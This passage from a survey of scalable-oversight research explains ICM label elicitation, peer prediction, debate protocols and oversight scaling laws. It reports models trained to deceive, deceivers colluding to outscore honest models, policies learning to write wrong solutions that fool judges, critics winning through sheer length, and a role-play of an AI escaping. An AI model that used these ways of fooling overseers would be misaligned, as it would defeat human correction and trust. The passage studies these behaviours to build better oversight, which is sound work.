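| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | 50 × P(D) | Contradictions | Score |
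|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 2 | −12.3 |

The top row gives the sensible labels, and the second row reverses them all. The reversed labels are also consistent and fairly easy to predict from one another, but they score lower because the model has learned what "harmless" means. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) can't choose between the two rows, since its loss is the same for a probe and its reverse. The third row gives favourable labels to both honesty and hacking the tests, so its labels are hard to predict from one another.

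The bottom row has the best score, although its labels contain two contradictions. Models readily copy a label that every example shares, and with α at 50, the two contradictions lower the score very little. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions in the labels, so their search also removes them directly.

### Searching for the best labels

A dataset of 2,560 true-or-false questions has 2^2560 possible sets of labels. That is far too many to try, so ICM searches for a good set step by step.

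1. Pick a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, which may or may not have a label already. Favour unlabelled examples that a consistency rule connects to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable, given all the other labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
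5. Keep the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2.

T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 rounds, so a change that lowers the score by 5 is kept 61% of the time at the start and 2% of the time by then. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search get away from a poor starting point. Step 4 also helps, because a correct new label can overturn earlier wrong ones. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

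A developer can then use the finished labels as examples in a prompt or as training data.

### Results on questions people can answer

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on labels from other sources. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model for arithmetic and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks.

| Task | ICM's labels | Comparison labels | CCS probe |
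|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school arithmetic problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choice per pair) | 53.0% |

Without any examples, the base models scored between 48% and 60%. ICM came so close to the correct answers that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They deleted the answers from the data file and ran ICM again, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

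The helpfulness result is limited evidence that ICM can improve on human judgement, because human opinion still defined the right answer. Each test answer was the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. Training on ICM's labels produced a model that agreed with the majority more often than training on the human labels did.

Wen and colleagues also made a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with errors placed at random. Models did substantially worse with these labels. ICM's errors presumably fit the rule the model is already following, so they disrupt it less.

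To train a chat assistant, the researchers changed the method so that the examples no longer all had to fit into one prompt. The new version trains the model on part of the labelled data, has it relabel the rest, and repeats. They used the resulting labels to train a reward model, the network that scores answers during reinforcement learning. In the original 2025 experiment, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with this reward model won 60% of comparisons with one whose reward model had learned from human labels. Another Anthropic reward model judged the comparisons.

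In a January 2026 revision of the paper, Wen and colleagues report a test with the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant trained without human labels matched the human-supervised one on average. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where they suspect the human labels were especially good.

The reward models show a similar limit. With 5,000 training pairs, ICM's labels did slightly better than human ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. If human labels limited capable models, the more capable one should have gained more from doing without them. On these tasks, people were still good enough to teach it something. Wen and colleagues expect the result to reverse once models are broadly superhuman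 at the task.

### Guessing an author's gender

In one experiment, the researchers used a task on which the model already did better than its human judges. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on the judges' ability.

The model was right 79.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 80.5% of the time with correct labels. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels gave worse results than ICM, as one would expect if the quality of those labels limited the model's accuracy.

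The human baseline was small. Wen and colleagues hired five freelancers, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, to label 48 training examples and 100 test examples. With so few test examples, chance alone could move the human score by up to about ten points in either direction. That isn't enough to explain a 20-point gap, but the annotators received no training and had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

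People with better tools had already done much better. *Mining the Blogosphere* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2007) studied the same collection of blogs and found that men used more articles and prepositions, and women more personal pronouns. A program that counted such words identified the blogger's gender 80.5% of the time. It had each blogger's complete output, about 7,300 words on average, so the comparison with single posts is loose. Still, the model was superhuman compared with five unaided readers, but perhaps not compared with researchers using a word-counting program.

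The experiment shows that human accuracy need not limit ICM's labels. It also gives evidence about which truth-like feature those labels follow. ICM could have produced the labels a typical reader would give, which would have been about 60% accurate, but its results were close to those from the true labels.

The likely reason is that the training text contained a great deal about the truth and very little about people's opinion of it. A writer's gender affects what they write, so a model that represents it can predict their text better, while readers rarely write down their guesses about the gender of anonymous bloggers. The same may not be true of other tasks. For the new compound from the medical example, the text would contain toxicologists' opinions but no result.

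The model also learned to guess authors' gender by training on human writing. That writing could contain the necessary patterns even if nobody was good at guessing gender, so the model's skill could exceed human ability. But gender is a fact about the human authors, which makes this an unusually favourable case for a model trained on their writing.

A later replication attempt makes the experiment a less impressive test of ICM. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the base model scored about 75% with no examples, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Correct labels raised this only to 78%. The replicators weren't sure why the figures differed, but one possible cause was a stray space at the end of the original prompt, which made Llama models predict a number instead of a word. Most of the superhuman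 ability was therefore available with a well-formed prompt and no examples.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer. The instructions were only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance.

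The model had a concept of the sun but no reason to associate it with better poems, because only one imaginary reader made that association. ICM can find a concept that the model has already learned and that the task description evokes, but it can't teach the model a new preference. Human labels could, because a person who prefers poems about the sun can show this by choosing them.

People still have to describe the task, and if they describe it vaguely, the model's most coherent reading may differ from what they meant. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic, that the method gives developers limited control over how the resulting model behaves. They suggest pairing it with a written set of principles, or constitution, for the model to follow. ICM would label which of two replies follows a principle better, and people would check that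 the model understood the principle as intended.

That check again requires a human overseer. If the questions are about leaflets, a person can read a sample of labels and see whether the model has understood "safe". If they are about new compounds, labels based on a slightly wrong concept may look as plausible as labels based on the right one.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

To find out which parts of ICM matter, Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods that never compute mutual predictability. They measured how much each method closed the gap between the untrained model and a model given correct labels.

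Examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap when used in prompts, because even examples with wrong answers show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer. On the helpfulness task, a single randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of correctly labelled ones. The difference was larger on arithmetic, where random labels reached about 61% and correct ones about 68%.

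Bootstrapping closed much of the gap. The model first answered some questions without examples. The researchers put eight of those answers into a prompt, had the model label more questions, and used the new labels as examples in the next round. When they also removed contradictions after each round, bootstrapping closed 83 to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99% with fine-tuning (further training on the labels).

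Bootstrapping also takes much less compute than ICM. ICM recalculates the probability of every existing label each time it considers a new one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the comparison as similar accuracy with far less compute.

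The project's supervisor wrote in the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that the follow-up had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Bootstrapping shows that the elaborate search is mostly unnecessary on these datasets, but not whether the method depends on mutual predictability, because choosing each label to fit the earlier ones tends to raise mutual predictability anyway.

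Shrivastava and colleagues found three other problems:

- They couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On the helpfulness data, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then collapsed to about 46%. A developer without the answers wouldn't know when to stop.
- The consistency rule for the misconceptions dataset used the answer key. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule required all four to have the same label. A model that knows London is a capital then gets Saint Petersburg right for free.
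- When they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten more points, while the simple methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. They didn't test ICM at this size.

Because of the leak, the 90.9% on misconceptions should count for less than the other scores. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole score, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule from this task made the results only moderately worse. The larger datasets matter more for judging label-free methods in general. Shrivastava and colleagues think training on 30,000 correct labels probably teaches the model something new, which a method that only draws out what the model already knows can't do.

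### Whose coherence the labels reflect

Apart from the leak, ICM largely fits the procedural claim in Burns's argument. It runs the same steps on human-level and superhuman tasks, and the gender experiment shows that its labels can be more accurate than people's. Whether success on human-level tasks carries over to superhuman ones depends on what, besides being correct, can make a set of labels coherent.

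Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give an example about sauces in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both their burgers and their fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more popular on fries, also at 35%, but only 17.5% choose that pair. Taking the most popular answer to each question separately could give mustard and ketchup. The most coherent pair is mayonnaise twice, because more people choose it.

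In this example, coherence picks out a type of person. It could do the same on harder questions, where a consistent school of thought may be easier to predict than a set of correct answers that never appeared together in the training text. Farquhar and colleagues raised the same objection to CCS, and Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the solution. It helps against arbitrary features, but a person's opinions are also predictable from one another.

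Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a related method that uses coherence together with N correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2b + log₂(e)

and b is the number of bits needed to describe all the true answers using the pretrained model's predictions. The more probable the model considers the true answers, taken together, the smaller b is. With 1,000 labels and δ at 0.05, the guarantee is about 70% accuracy if b is 20 and only about 10% if b is 200. The formula doesn't apply directly to ICM, which has no correct labels and uses a slightly different measure of coherence. But it expresses the dependence clearly. In the words of Qiu and colleagues, the supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained prior", meaning what the model learned from its training text.

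Experiments on opinions support this reading. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries answered survey questions. Its labels worked as well as the real survey answers, with 71.7% accuracy against 71.2%. But predictions for Nigeria and Russia didn't improve significantly over asking the model without examples, and those for Brazil got worse. Mahbub and colleagues think the method works least well for groups that are rare in the training text. Real answers to the four questions where ICM's labels were least certain raised accuracy for Nigeria by more than 30 points, to 70%, while answers to four randomly chosen questions gave only 42%. The 70% result came from a single run configuration.

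*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports similar success with moral judgements. ICM's labels agreed with crowdsourced verdicts on everyday conduct at least 81% of the time on all four models tested. Both studies used human opinion as the right answer, so they show that ICM can recover human opinion when that is the stated task. It is still unclear whether ICM also recovers human opinion when the stated task is to find the truth.

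One coherent set of labels for a thousand new compounds would follow the rule that a compound is safe if similar ones were. Another would follow the model's own understanding of chemistry. ICM would choose whichever set the model found easier to predict. The similarity rule is simple and appears throughout the toxicology literature, so ICM might well choose the labels that follow it. The arithmetic, misconception and gender tasks had no alternative as strong as this. When Canavan and colleagues added stronger alternatives, bootstrapping and other label-free methods did worse.

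In the online discussion, a commenter said their excitement about ICM would depend on how well it works in settings closer to the ones that matter most, such as when a model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something different.

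## Judges weaker than the systems they judge

Peer prediction and debate use an overseer that is less able than the system it judges, but give it an easier task than deciding what is true. In peer prediction, a weak model estimates how likely another system is to give a particular answer. In debate, two strong systems argue until they reach a point that the judge can settle. Researchers can widen the gap in ability and measure how often the verdicts are still right. This treats the gap as a matter of degree rather than a threshold beyond which oversight stops working.

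### Scoring answers by what they predict

Economists developed peer prediction to get honest answers from crowds when nobody can check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models, with three models in each round.

- The source gives the answer that earns the score.
- The target answers the same question.
- The expert, which can be far less able than the other two, estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, once without the source's answer and once with it.

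The source's score is

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.25 at first and 0.5 after reading the source's answer. The source scores log 0.5 − log 0.25 = log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability stays at 0.25, the source scores 0, and if it falls to 0.125, the source scores −0.69. The models take turns as source and target, and each model's overall score is the average of its scores as a source.

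The expert judges whether one answer makes another more likely, and never has to say whether either is right. A very small model may be able to do this with worked solutions to a hard physics problem that it can't solve itself. The method resembles internal coherence maximization, which uses mutual predictability to choose labels, except that here the answers come from different systems and a separate, weaker model does the predicting.

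Truthful answers should earn more because knowledge helps predict other people's answers, including their mistakes. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who hasn't solved it can do little to predict the solver's answer.

A theorem supports this intuition. The theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is before anyone reports one. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward on average.

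A small example with invented numbers shows why lying costs something. A model has concluded that a compound is harmful. Given that conclusion, the shared prior says the target will also answer "harmful" 70% of the time. If the model reports "harmful", the expert predicts exactly that, and the average value of log P(target's answer | source's answer) is

0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61

If the model reports "safe" instead, the expert expects the target to say "harmful" only 20% of the time. The average becomes

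0.7 × log 0.2 + 0.3 × log 0.8 = −1.19

The other term in the score is the same in both cases, so the lie lowers the score by 0.58 on average. The calculation works only because the expert and the source agree on what each answer implies about the others.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since models learn from different data, and they prove a second theorem without it. Participants and experts may now have different priors, provided that all of these are independent draws from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with at most ε to gain from lying, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

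[16(I₀ + L₀) / ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ]

Here I₀ limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, L₀ limits how far two priors can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and the same number of experts. The main experiments used four participants and one expert, so the guarantee does not support their results.

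### A tiny expert and a much larger model

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To try to undo the damage, they had four copies of the Llama model answer questions from a set of about 37,000 across 85 subjects, and told one copy to deceive. A model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size, acted as the expert. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

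The method recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers in training. It also worked better than directly asking a model which answers were good, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Surprisingly, peer prediction became better at telling honest from deceptive answers as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the model being evaluated was more than 100 times the expert's size.

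They compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the testimony changes little. A juror who depends on the testimony predicts much better if it is honest and much worse if it is false, so honest and deceptive sources get very different scores.

The pattern held when the participants came from different model families, when honest and deceptive participants were equal in number, and when the deception emerged from ordinary training on human feedback instead of from instructions. It was less consistent in some other comparisons. An expert with 7 billion parameters scored the honest version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on 81% of questions. An expert with 360 million parameters did the same for a 3-billion-parameter model on 80% of questions, so a gap evidently isn't necessary for catching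 deception.

A more able expert made the detection of wrong answers worse, which is a different task from detecting lies. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participants with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
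| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. Averaging by subject raises the overall correlation to 0.50. But with the largest expert the correlation was negative, and correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. A developer who picks the wrong expert could therefore train a model towards error.

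Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it reintroduces the distinction between human-level and superhuman tasks during validation, because the best expert on those questions may not be the best on questions about new compounds.

### Collusion and shared errors

The theorems consider one participant lying while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four with different numbers of deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest models, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. A 360-million-parameter expert was more robust, giving unclear results only when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a deceptive participant would on the whole have scored higher by switching to honesty.

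Models can fail in the same way without colluding. The mechanisms in the theorems reward participants for reporting what they believe, and several models trained on much the same text may share the same false belief. For example, all the other models might call the new compound safe because similar compounds were.

- If the expert already expects this, the target's answer is certain in advance. Every source scores log 1 − log 1 = 0, so the truth earns nothing and neither does a lie.
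- If the expert starts with no view and gives "safe" a probability of 0.5, a source that says "safe" might raise it to 0.9 and score 0.59. A source that correctly says "harmful" might lower it to 0.1 and score −1.61.

A well-informed source could avoid the penalty by writing that the compound is harmful but that most models will call it safe. This would help the expert predict the target, as intended in the theory. But a model trained on the score would learn to do this only if adding the second statement reliably raised its score, and a developer would still have to work out which of the two statements to believe.

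The closest evidence comes from differences between subjects. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' priors differ less in science and mathematics. Popular misconceptions might also contribute, since many writers repeat the same mistakes about general knowledge and models could share them. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

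Peer prediction removes one form of the distinction, because the expert doesn't need to be good at the task. Instead, it requires that enough participants have relevant knowledge and report it, and that their errors not all be in the same direction. People can't easily check these conditions for questions beyond human ability, and a shared pre-training distribution makes them less likely to hold.

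### Debate and the limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

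The theoretical argument replaces the human with a fast algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The more statements H is shown, the larger the class of questions it can help settle.

| What the judge sees | Formula | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P: those that a fast algorithm can answer |
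| One system's proposed answer or proof, x | There is an x for which H(q, x) = 1 | NP: those with answers that a fast algorithm can check |
| A proof x and an objection y | There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1 | The next levels of difficulty up |
| A debate whose length can grow polynomially | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE: those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

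Most of a human overseer's ordinary work falls in the second row, where the judge can check an answer but couldn't have produced it. Debate extends this to answers the judge couldn't check alone.

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can catch an error in a count it has no time to check in full. Suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge has time to test only one number. The claimant must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 26. It gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, which is right, and 11 for the rest, which is one too many. The other debater, the challenger, points to the upper half. The claimant must then divide that range too, and it must again count the extra prime in one of the halves. After seven divisions a single number is left, perhaps 99, and the claimant has to call it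 prime. The judge sees that 99 is 9 × 11, and the claimant loses.

For a million numbers, the same debate takes 20 divisions, and the judge still tests one number. The judge's work hardly grows, because the challenger knows where the error is and does the searching. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of a transcript a judge has to read. For questions that a fast algorithm can answer, nobody has proved that a judge ever needs more than log n + 6 bits, where n is the length of the question in bits. That is about 26 bits for a question a million bits long. Proving that a judge sometimes needs more would improve on the best known lower bounds for circuit size, a central open problem in computer science.

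Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns revealing three pixels each, and the liar had to choose its false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels in total, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar couldn't misreport a pixel, which made the game easier for the honest debater than an argument in words would be.

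Irving and colleagues called the complexity results an analogy. Unlike an algorithm that gets every small question right, a person can make mistakes, and may reject a sound argument for a conclusion they dislike. Irving and colleagues expected that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the debaters, and said that whether people are above it is an open question. Debate therefore still depends on a threshold, but in theory that threshold is set by how well the judge handles the final, simple claims, and it doesn't rise as the debaters get stronger.

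### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because the challenger can always tell which half contains the error. The original theory guaranteed this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters may both know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Barnes reported in 2020 that it arose naturally in debate experiments.

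Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate obfuscation with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. The claimant says the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but can only guess which. If the challenger guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that contains no factor. The judge eventually checks a number in that range, finds that it isn't a factor, and accepts the false claim.

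Similarly, an argument that the new compound is safe might have 200 steps that each seem reasonable to a chemist, with an error in one of them that neither system can locate.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offered a first solution. Its protocols let an honest debater win with limited computation, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how every part works in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The original form of debate avoided this by examining only the disputed part.

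Prover-estimator debate tries to keep both advantages. It gives the debaters different jobs.

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each combination of them is to be true. It doesn't have to identify the false one.
3. The prover picks one smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks that claim down in turn.
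4. At the end, a person judges a simple claim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more if the error was large.

Suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion, because the chance that all ten are true is zero. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick, the next error is at most 0.01. The prover has almost nothing to gain, because hiding the flaw from the estimator also hides it from the prover.

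Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can withstand any dishonest prover with effort comparable to the prover's, and that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each smaller claim has probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of 200 steps fails has ρ = 200, so if each step has a 1% chance of error, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

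The protocol rejects a true claim if every correct argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which is reasonable because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. But a superhuman system's best arguments might be unstable in this way.

The guarantees also weaken as debates get longer. An honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, which is a weak training signal. The bound on the estimator's effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. These are worst-case figures, and results in practice could be better. An early version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof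 fail. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

### What the theory asks of the judge

All of these protocols assume that the final human judgement is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse what happens when the person makes mistakes. In their setting, a single AI system defends a claim, such as that a conference schedule has no clashes, while a person checks parts of the claim.

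Suppose the schedule has to meet ten requirements but fails one, and the person picks a requirement at random for each check, with repeats allowed. The chance of missing the clash in 20 checks is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. But the person might also find a clash that isn't there. If they are right 99% of the time, a perfect schedule passes all 20 checks with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If they are right 95% of the time, that falls to 36%. More checks therefore protect against false claims only if the person is reliable enough on each one. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee a low error rate only if they are given limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out.

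Such limits are much harder to work out for scientific judgements than for a schedule. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that breaking a research question into parts can leave parts that experts still disagree on, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. A debate about the new compound might come down to whether a table shows liver damage in three of 40 rats, which anyone can check. But it might instead come down to how well effects on rats' livers predict effects on people's over ten years. That question is narrower than the original one, but the judge may be no better at answering it.

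### Measuring oversight against the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measured how oversight changes as the gap widens, using Elo ratings. Chess players use these ratings to turn results into a scale of ability. If an overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%.

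In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated each model's general ability using people's votes between chatbots' replies. They then had the models play four games that resemble oversight, and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent. The separate ratings matter because a 400-point lead in general ability can mean a larger or smaller lead in a particular game.

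The paper uses the fitted ratings to estimate how often a longer process would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. The estimates assume that the final system starts 400 points ahead of the first overseer and that each game uses the best number of steps.

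| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot deliberately hidden faults in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is far higher than those for the other three games, but it is less than two points above chance. A judge who chose sides by tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

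The ratings behind it are more encouraging. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed level. A stronger debater was no harder to judge, presumably because its opponent was stronger too. This fits the theory, in which the judge's own ability matters, not the gap between judge and debaters. On one of the other three question sets, however, the judges' ratings barely rose either. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

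### When a critic helps a weak judge

Ratings don't explain why a particular judge succeeds or fails. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) looked for the reason by testing whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels to use as a training reward. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer.

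The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program could check. The score, from 0 to 100, averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking during the debate.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in score with a critic | Verdicts with the judge's own checking |
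|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

The critic made a clear difference for three of the five pairs. The gain for the largest Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained statistically significant. When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. In training, that error is more harmful than rejecting a correct solution because it rewards a model for bad reasoning.

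Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The share of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts that involved checking fell from 82% to 31%, because the judge summarized the debaters' claims instead of testing them.

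A capability gap therefore helped, as it did in peer prediction. The Gemini judge could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it gained at least as much as all but one of the other judges because it could check a specific objection to a solution it couldn't have found. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The results also can't fully separate the effects of these two conditions from those of the models' general ability.

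Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about long, branching debates, where debate should in theory be most powerful.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

A judge's improved accuracy on a fixed set of answers may not last during training, because the model being trained can learn what the judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the Flash model also learned to act as a critic and was rewarded when the judge rejected a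 solution.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, since a developer without the answers wouldn't know when to stop training. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for it.

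The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also keeps a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment they describe, by Wells and colleagues, accuracy improved on easier problems, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

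Word limits address a bias that the researchers could see, but a model far more able than its judge might find one that nobody has noticed. The threshold that Irving and colleagues described would then rise after all, because a judge good enough for today's debaters might not be good enough for stronger ones.

### Human judges

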